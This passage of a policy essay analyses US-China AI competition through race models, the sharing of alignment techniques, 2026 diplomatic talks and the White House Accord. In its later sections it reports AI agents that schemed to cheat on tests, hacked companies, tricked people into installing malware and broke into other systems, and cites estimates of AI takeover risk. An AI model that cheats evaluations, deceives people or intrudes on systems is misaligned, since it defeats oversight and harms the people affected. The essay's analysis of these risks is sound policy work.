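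In the experiment, a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager would call such a race highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety.

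They also ask whether a race is safer when each state knows how capable its rival is. In their model, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little to fear, but states that learn they are close may drastically reduce safety to get ahead. On balance, races in the model are safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Public information was often more dangerous in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but in that model even the slightest lead guaranteed victory.

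Whether America and China should want to know more about each other's AI therefore depends on what a small lead is worth. If the sudden leap to superintelligence that Katzke and Futerman describe is coming, a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, and learning that the race is close would be dangerous. If Bauschard is right that many leads are small and temporary, better information should calm both sides. An adviser who exaggerates how close China is risks doing harm in either case. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite earlier research showing that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, and so run a greater risk than if it knew the truth.

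The race also becomes more dangerous the more the risk of disaster depends on the eventual loser's safety, relative to the winner's. That gives America another reason to want both China's AI and its own to be aligned.

### Gan's model of racing companies

Developers can also respond to better safety by moving faster, without changing the kind of system they build. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how much of the safety benefit this would offset. The paper models three companies during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

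In his model, danger grows with the capability of the systems and the speed at which companies improve them, and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing down helps because researchers know more by the time the most dangerous systems arrive.

The three racing companies get through the period in 18 months. If a common rule set the same pace for all of them, chosen to maximise their combined profits, they would take 69 months. The risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent in the race and about 6 per cent under the rule.

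The difference comes from what each company counts as a cost. A company that slows down loses ground to its competitors but gets only a third of the credit for the danger it avoids. It will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger, which Gan measures as a cumulative hazard, by at least:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount on future profits, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies and Gan's values of r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule, no company falls behind by waiting, so the threshold drops to 0.25 per cent.

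Gan then makes every company spend more of its computing on safety:

| Share of computing spent on safety | Share the racing companies spend on capability research | Risk of catastrophe in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety computing lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, a large improvement that still leaves a catastrophe more likely than not. The companies respond by raising capability research from half of their computing to three quarters, the most that the safety requirement allows. Under a common rule with the same amount of safety computing, the risk is 4.1 per cent. In this model, better safety alone won't slow the race under the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed.

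Gan also considers a case closer to cheaper safety, in which each month of safety research produces 25 per cent more knowledge. The risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to their original speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66. Across the larger improvements he tests, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the benefit. Roughly two thirds or more remains, which is encouraging for the adviser and fits Modeling Cooperation's view that a complete reversal is unlikely.

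The very low risk under the common rule depends on companies putting only 0.06 per cent of their computing into capability research for more than five years. If the rule could delay the final stage by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47 per cent, not far below the 53.6 per cent with heavy safety spending and no rule. A government that could negotiate only a short delay might therefore gain about as much from safety research as from the agreement.

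These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he assumes a rate at which safety research produces results. He also assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing on capability research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to do so. If he starts from a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, so coordination still helps, but there is less risk for it to remove.

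The model is also about companies, which lose a commercial prize if they come second, and it doesn't include enmity between states. A government that feared conquest might race harder than the companies in Gan's model, while one that expected to share in the benefits of its rival's AI might race less. Gan also fixes the share that companies spend on safety, so they can't choose it themselves.

### Safety research during a pause

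In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan considers two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If only the leader adopts certain safety rules, it can reduce its own risk of causing a catastrophe but increase the risk to the world. These rules slow the leader late in the process, when its rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. One such rule resembles Amodei's waiting period for using new models in AI research.

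If both countries pause, each must worry that the other will secretly start again. At the beginning, the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, which gives the leader time to notice and respond. But the number of chips keeps growing during the pause, so by month 24 the follower would need less than six months. As that time shrinks, each country has to pay for more monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

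If both countries do safety research and can verify each other's work, it postpones this point to month 25.5 by making the pause more valuable to each of them and a secret restart less tempting. In a race, by contrast, safety work encourages developers to go faster. Halving the cost of monitoring would help even more than safety research, extending the agreement to month 31.8.

These dates also depend on assumed values for what each country would gain and lose, and on how fast computing grows. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, but on Gan's figures the two countries would lose their reason to keep the agreement less than halfway through, even with matched safety research.

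## Whether rivals share a safety advantage or keep it

Aschenbrenner wondered whether companies would keep valuable alignment techniques as trade secrets, and governments face the same choice. An adviser who persuades a minister that safe AI gives a country a lead over its rivals can expect the minister to classify the research results, because a technique that China also uses gives America no lead. But if a Chinese system escapes control because its developers lacked that technique, the damage may spread beyond China.

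Keeping safety research secret would be a change from past practice. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2022 work on feedback training, and all the major laboratories came to use it. American and Chinese researchers also often work together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though Americans still do most of this research without foreign co-authors. Knowledge has flowed from China too, as when a team at Microsoft's research laboratory there introduced residual networks in 2015, which greatly advanced AI everywhere.

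Keeping a safety technique from China would also mean keeping it from most Americans, since Chinese researchers can read anything published in a journal. American companies that didn't know the technique would go on building systems without it, and one of them might have an accident it could have prevented.

### When giving a technique away pays

A state deciding whether to give its rival a safety technique has to compare the danger this removes with the speed it adds. Let c be the cut in the chance that the rival causes a disaster for both states, after allowing for any risk compensation. Let g be the increase in the rival's chance of winning the race. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a disaster costs each state 1 and losing costs e, the state's enmity. Giving the technique away then pays, roughly, if:

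c > g · e

| | Gives the rival little speed | Gives the rival a lot of speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Removes much of the danger from the rival's accidents** | Give it away. Example: a lock that stops unauthorised use | Depends on how much the state dreads losing. Example: a training method that makes AI both more obedient and more useful |
| **Removes little of that danger** | Makes little difference. Example: a common format for test results | Keep it. Example: a method that mostly raises test scores |

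The training method in the top right-hand cell is the hardest to decide about, and it is also the one for which the advantage argument is most persuasive. AE Studio wants Washington to fund alignment because it improves performance, but the more a technique improves performance, the more America gives up by letting China have it. Sharing a technique that only prevents accidents gives up little, but a minister who cares only about winning has less reason to fund it.

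*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) gives an example that belongs in the top left-hand cell. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

Whether to share the technique depends on how dangerous the adversary's model was without it. Suppose the extra capability raises China's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the Chinese model had a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the technique removes 2.5 percentage points of risk, and America should share it however much it fears losing, because e is always less than 1. If the chance was only 1 per cent, the technique removes 0.25 points, and America should share it only if e is below 0.25. A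 minister who thinks AI disasters are far-fetched would set c at zero and would not share the technique.

Advocates designed the advantage argument for this kind of minister. It can persuade someone who doesn't fear an accident to fund safety research, but it can't persuade them to let China have the results, because that requires believing in the danger.

A safety technique may not stay secret for long. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies already hire people who know American methods. If those companies would learn a technique within six months, keeping it secret gives the United States at most six months of exclusive use, during which Chinese laboratories would be running powerful systems without it.

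### Locks for the other side's warheads

The best-known precedent is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear warhead. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept warheads at bases in Europe where somebody might seize them. A rogue Soviet officer with an unlocked warhead would have endangered Americans too, so the US government told the Soviets about the idea. Such a lock is worth sharing with a rival because it doesn't make a warhead more powerful or a missile more accurate.

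Accounts differ on how much the United States told the Soviet Union about its nuclear weapon locks. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs, and could do so because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied such transfers in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), says it shared only the general concept.

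Ding argues that what a state can share depends on the technology as well as politics. A rival can act on a simple idea after hearing it once, but a complicated system also requires know-how that nobody has written down, so the two sides' specialists have to work closely together. That takes trust, and the specialists may give away other secrets.

Washington declined later requests for the locks from China in the 1990s and Pakistan after 2001. By then, the American locks were built deep into the warhead's electronics, and explaining one could have revealed how the weapon worked. Pakistan did receive other help guarding its arsenal. A safety technique also helps only if the rival is willing to install it. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that Pakistani officials worried an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

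If Ding is right, the idea behind an alignment technique could easily reach Beijing through a published paper or a lecture. A technique that depends on the skill of the engineers who run it would be much harder to share, and those engineers also know a lot about making models more capable.

The comparison with AI fails in some ways. Developers build alignment into a model through training instead of adding it as a separate part, like a lock, so a full explanation of how they aligned the model may also explain how they made it useful. An alignment technique is also harder to verify than a lock, because nobody can be sure it will still work in a much stronger system. If America shared a technique that later failed, it might have encouraged China to switch on a system that China would otherwise have left off.

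Governments also own their nuclear warheads, while private companies own the leading AI models. To share an alignment method with China, the US government might first have to get it from a company that regards it as a trade secret. In the 1960s, officials on both sides already agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a disaster. By contrast, Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

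### Research that rivals could do together

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, describe four ways in which joint safety research could backfire on a state:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways. A state that hoped to have those capabilities to itself would be worse off even if both sides gained equally.
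- It could help the rival more than the leader, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources that the rival gets to use along the way.
- It could expose other national secrets. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon, for example, draw on sensitive information about such weapons.
- It could give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, such as by planting a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

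They compare four areas of research against these risks. They don't claim to rank them definitively, but they find two particularly well suited to cooperation: verification, meaning ways for a country to check what another is doing with its AI, and shared protocols, meaning agreed procedures for safety work.

Verification does little to make a model more capable. It also works only if both sides trust the tools, which is a good reason to develop them together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the two governments make progress on arms control. Similar work on AI could weaken a common objection to slowing down, that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

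But verification and protocols don't themselves make AI systems obey. Washington could cooperate on both and still keep its best alignment methods to itself. That would suit a minister who wants to win, but it would leave Chinese developers to work out alignment alone. Bucknall and colleagues allow for sharing a technique that reliably reduces the risk of an AI copying or improving itself without human approval, as long as sharing it lowers the overall danger and reveals nothing sensitive.

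### Knowledge in return for restraint

A leader that shares knowledge for the sake of its own safety might also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race to "transformative" AI in which the winner gains a great deal and new technologies can harm both sides. The leader offers the laggard some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of technology.

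In the model, paying the laggard to stay out of the race fails, though it would be simpler. If the leader pays in instalments, it eventually gets so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, so the leader stops paying. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Shared knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. Neither side has to monitor the other perfectly. The laggard also receives technology the leader has already tested, so it doesn't repeat the leader's mistakes. Stafford and Trager don't model safety spending, but they expect such a deal would also reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety.

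The two states can reach a deal only if the gap between them is the right size. When small advances in AI are worth little, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When such advances are worth more and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader into a deal. In some conditions the gap can also be too small for a deal.

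The bargain resembles the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that give up the bomb get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. The protection of nuclear-armed allies also gave some countries a reason to hold back, and critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology. The treaty mostly restrained countries that had no bomb, and it didn't end the race between the two superpowers. That makes it less useful as a precedent for a bargain with China, which has the world's second most advanced AI industry.

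The model is a problem for anyone who wants safety to produce a permanent lead. Rosenblatt promises America "lasting technological dominance", and Amodei wants to widen the gap with chip controls. If they succeed, China will be unable to resume the race, and so will have no assurance that America would keep its side of a bargain. A minister therefore cannot aim for both a lead that China could never close and a deal that depends on China being able to close it.

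America also needs something to trade. Beijing won't give up much for knowledge that Chinese companies already get free by distilling American models and reading American research. Better security at American laboratories would therefore give Washington more to offer.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan says that if Chinese officials offer to do more on safety only in exchange for looser chip controls, the Americans should walk away. He argues that making AI safe is a long and changing problem, and that a government working on it half-heartedly as a favour to another country won't solve it. This is a weaker objection to Stafford and Trager than it seems, because they want to bargain for restraint, and a state can refrain from building something without any enthusiasm. Sheehan is talking about research and testing, which people do badly if they don't care about the result.

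He calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, so each country would reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The two governments would still talk. They could warn each other about new threats and share methods of detecting dangerous abilities, such as the ability to evade a human operator's control. They would also learn what precautions the other side takes. He expects that without this information, leaders in each country would assume the other had abandoned safety altogether.

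That fits Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's finding that races are usually safer when rivals know more about each other, unless a small lead decides the outcome. But their model covers knowledge of a rival's capabilities, while Sheehan wants each side to know how careful the other is.

He thinks that in a long conversation, experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, so he doesn't ask either side to trust the other's promises. He accepts that people who understand a danger may still not act against it. Chinese visitors who met only the testers at CAISI would be impressed by American understanding but learn nothing about the Pentagon's decision to rank speed above alignment.

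Some of what the experts would discuss is sensitive because, as Sheehan admits, working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to create it. If a technical exchange looks too risky, he would have the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead. He also warns Americans not to assume that they would always be the ones sharing what they know, since their lead in safety tests is "far from guaranteed" and a future breakthrough could come from China. A leading country that expects to need its rival's discoveries one day has a selfish reason to keep the exchange open.

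### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in May that their governments should hold talks on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on developing and governing the technology for the good of humanity, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The September summit in Washington produced more specific terms. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, to continue in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House described the same two measures but called the first the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also said the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*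 (2026), but the Chinese text uses only "AI".

In both versions, the dialogue is about risks and benefits, not who is ahead. But that month Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was speaking of AI in general, but an official who applied the remark to safety techniques would keep them secret.

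The incident channel requires much less openness than a technical exchange. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into other people's systems. The country they came from would need a way to assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks whether the text defines an "incident", which might include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Governments can also report only what they know, and OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

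Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out American hopes for the US-China AI dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Some of these practices are shared protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider well suited to cooperation. Discussing tests for weapons knowledge, however, could expose secrets, a risk they also identify. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Bessent spoke of limiting shared risks while competing for supremacy, and said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

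The presidents met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese readout cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese readout included a promise of more cooperation on AI. It added that neither side had announced a major breakthrough and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

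In his speech to the summit, Trump called AI almost entirely positive but said that its negative aspects required great care. He then rejected any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted his position with Xi Jinping's.

The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This account of the new agreement comes from Bessent and is more specific than Xi's reported words about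 human control.

Bessent said that this agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This reverses the advantage argument, which presents safety as the way to get ahead.

In these statements, both governments justified the talks by pointing to a shared danger. American officials also often mentioned their lead, but they treated it as something to protect from the talks, and neither side claimed that safety would help it win. This is what one would expect if officials avoid discussing anything that brings an advantage. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. This is consistent with the table, because chips greatly speed up a rival's AI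 development but don't in themselves make its AI safer.

Observers disagree about whether a lead makes a state more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in being ahead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. If officials in Beijing agree, they may take an American offer to exchange safety methods as a sign of weakness and wait for a better one.

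## What the argument has achieved in Washington

An official who accepts the advantage argument might repeat it in a speech, fund safety research, write a rule, or hold back a model that the government would like to use. Officials give up nothing by making a speech, so speeches are weak evidence of persuasion. A rule or a delay is better evidence that someone has changed their mind, but the cause could as easily be an accident as an adviser's argument.

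### From Biden's memorandum to Vance's speech

American officials were linking safety to national strength before AE Studio published its essay. In October 2024, Joe Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, whose full title lists advancing American leadership, using AI for national security, and fostering safe and trustworthy AI. Later officials who link safety to national strength may therefore not have got the idea from advocates.

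Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office and issued his own three days later. In Abiri's reading, he treated AI safeguards in that order as threats to American technological leadership. At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. He warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". But he complained that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and spy services, so he took security seriously while dismissing restraint.

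AE Studio published its essay two weeks later. The essay noted that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had called the change of subject "bracing", and it agreed with him that nobody could now halt or slow AI development. That agreement probably made the essay easier for Republicans to accept. It also conceded, unprompted, that restraint was not an option, though the same administration held back an American model fourteen months later.

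On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his announcement, he complained about censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, but he still told the centre to test models for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

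The institute dropped "safety" from its name but kept much of its work and at least some of its staff. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, was its head of safety from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Advocates can count the agency's survival as a modest success for the language of security, since its testers soon proved useful against DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. But company lobbying explains the survival at least as well. In October 2024, a coalition including several leading AI developers asked Congress to make the institute permanent. A single federal tester suits companies that might otherwise have to satisfy many U.S. states.

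### The reason in the AI Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) came out on 23 July with the title *Winning the Race* on its cover. It opens with Trump's claim that "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is a national security imperative. One passage then makes a case for safety research that an advocate could almost have written:

1. Engineers know in general how large language models work, but often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer.
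2. That makes it hard to predict what any one system will do.
3. An unpredictable system is hard to use in defence, or anywhere else "where lives are at stake".
4. The United States could therefore use AI more fully in national security if researchers made breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness.

Interpretability means studying a model's internals to work out how it reaches its answers. Control covers ways to keep a system from doing harm even if it has the wrong goals. A robust system keeps working properly when somebody tries to trick it.

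The White House recommended a research programme on all three, led by DARPA with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also wanted to make them a priority in the next national research plan and to invite academics to a "hackathon" to look for faults in AI systems.

This is mostly the performance route, but it also draws on the permission route, since a commander who can predict a system has better grounds for deploying it. But the passage describes only an absolute advantage. It explains how America could do more with its own AI, but not why China couldn't use the same breakthroughs. The officials who wrote it may have thought the plan's title made that explanation unnecessary.

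The passage does not use the word "alignment" either. The word appears elsewhere in the plan, where the White House asks CAISI to study the "alignment" of Chinese models with Communist Party talking points. Advocates who wanted Washington to fund research into AI systems' actual goals got part of what they wanted, under other names.

In another passage, officials blame slow adoption of AI in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and unclear standards for managing risk. This resembles the Center for AI Policy's argument that safety attracts users. They propose national standards, but also a "try-first" culture, in which organisations would gain confidence by using AI before anybody had proved it safe. Under the plan, federal agencies would also develop better ways of measuring AI systems, build sites for testing them, and meet at least twice a year to compare methods.

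The White House showed no enthusiasm for restraining AI companies. In its plan, it told agencies to consider withholding AI funding from states whose rules might make the spending less effective, and it called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden in case they burdened AI innovation. Accepting the whole plan would mean funding research into why models misbehave while opposing most laws that could stop a company from releasing a model that misbehaves.

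### Whether advocates can claim the programme

AE Studio may have influenced the plan, which proposed a DARPA programme in July. AE Studio had asked for DARPA-style funding in February and had spent months talking to Republican staff. But several other people had come up with the same idea.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, tried to produce systems that soldiers could understand and trust to the right degree. A later programme studied how to defend AI against deception. The armed forces had paid for work on interpretability and robustness for years because they wanted weapons and tools that worked.

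Dario Amodei of Anthropic was another. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, three months before the plan, he urged governments and companies to work much harder on interpretability. He also expected it to bring commercial advantages in industries where customers need decisions explained. His essay matches the plan's first subject more closely than AE Studio's does, and his company had a direct interest in that subject.

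The White House had also received more than 10,000 public comments on what the plan should contain. Unless the people who drafted the passage say which argument persuaded them, outsiders cannot know. The advantage argument probably helped officials justify research that the military already had reasons to want. That achievement is small but real, because a good justification can protect a programme when budgets are tight.

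Funding would be better evidence, but the passage gives no sum, deadline or target, and a White House plan can't appropriate money. In March 2024, Congress allowed the new AI Safety Institute up to $10 million, less than half of what Scott Alexander thought one large company would need for its own tests. A DARPA programme could be much bigger, but part of it could be existing work relabelled, a practice that one of AE Studio's readers worried about. The plan could be credited with new research only if DARPA spent more on these subjects than it had already intended to.

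### The return of testing before release

By 2026, Washington was acting on AI safety more to protect America from dangerous AI than to gain the benefits of reliable AI. In April, officials held back Anthropic's Mythos model because it was good at hacking. In May, CAISI arranged to test models from three more developers before release.

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that made such testing more formal. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes a voluntary pre-release review of what the order calls "covered frontier models". The order also includes a clearinghouse for information about cyberattacks, new instructions for defending federal agencies, and more hiring. Biden's order, which Trump had revoked 17 months earlier, had required developers to report their safety tests to the government.

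This was a large change of position, and the advantage argument explains little of it. An official who wanted better American AI would have funded research, as the Action Plan proposed, whereas one who feared hackers would ask to see new models first and strengthen the government's own computers. Trump also signed the order without a livestream or public ceremony, though he might have made more of the occasion if he had thought of testing as a way to beat China.

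The argument was still circulating among people who advise the government. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a long paper by RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon. RAND's two goals for the arrival of superintelligence are to secure America's geopolitical advantage and to make sure that humanity survives with control over its future. Because nobody knows how the technology will develop, RAND wants the government to spend now on keeping its options open, including on safety research, ways of verifying a future agreement, and plans for emergencies.

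RAND's reasoning is broader than AE Studio's. A minister who follows it would pay for verification tools without having decided whether to sign an agreement, so it leaves room for restraint, which AE Studio had given up. But RAND was offering advice, which the government had not adopted.

State lawmakers gave a different reason for acting, which was to protect the public and essential services. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, the sponsors of three state laws cited AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. They called these incidents "a warning shot". An opponent who doubted that China would ever catch up could have accepted their whole argument.

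### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after rejecting Amodei's slowdown on the ground that America had to stay ahead, Trump signed an agreement with six technology executives. Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

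- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees them all and receives the reports.

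The Action Plan's research passage did not mention model alignment, but companies later promised the president they would monitor it. If an auditor finds that a model ignores instructions and the company corrects the model, the accord will have produced the kind of reliability the adviser promised the minister.

But the accord has large gaps. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it and it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can choose its own examiner, perhaps a lenient one. Gan notes that companies don't have to publish the results. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, although his company had agreed to government testing in May.

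The text also puts no limit on how fast companies develop AI. A voluntary pledge on speed would probably have achieved little. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent under a common rule. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and agreed that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law one day, though such a law would still not limit how fast each company could go.

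### Who wanted the accord

Safety incidents are the most obvious explanation for the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The companies specifically promised to stop their models from getting into other people's systems, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that year. Those incidents could have prompted the clause without any argument about competition with China.

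The companies had their own reasons. A voluntary text spared them a compulsory one, at least for the time being, and they needed to reassure investors, which an outside auditor could help them do. In a draft share prospectus leaked that week, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip seller Nvidia, also made the advantage argument, by the trust route. Sitting beside Trump, he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Trump presented the accord as proof that a divided industry could govern itself, and that morning he had vowed not to "stifle" the technology. He seems to have seen the companies' promises as a way to keep AI development going without new laws.

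The companies got permission to proceed, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they had to offer much less for it than he expected. He thought a frightened society would demand a convincing solution to alignment. Instead, the companies gave the president a page of promises, and Sacks declared that they were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei also signed, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

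On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a definition within 60 days. Safety advocates had used "superintelligence" for years to describe a system that might escape human control. Trump used it as praise for AI in general, so officials can evidently adopt the safety debate's language without its concerns.

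### The follow-up since October

On 4 October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Public unease probably had something to do with the force's creation, since a government that wanted only to beat China would be unlikely to start by consulting religious organisations and consumers. But Clayton's job also includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* reports, and an intelligence chief is a natural choice for that.

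The Justice Department added its own task force on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it will protect American AI from foreign governments, international criminals and fraudsters. Because this work includes security against rival states, it fits the fourth route to an advantage, protecting a lead from theft, better than anything in the accord does. But officials wanted to stop Chinese theft long before anyone told them that safety would help them win.

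Outside the administration, calls for restraint grew stronger and relied on the danger of AI itself. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari demands an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, that humanity could lose control of AI that improves itself. Wang had told Trump in January 2025 that America must win "the AI War". Christiano, who worked at the agency that Lutnick renamed, also now thinks that developers should probably slow down. He argues from the evidence that models cheat and deceive, and he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

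Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the companies. If Democrats write a law, the companies' promises may matter more, because legislators could copy the four layers instead of inventing their own.

On 3 December, Clayton's task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they agreed:

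| By | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

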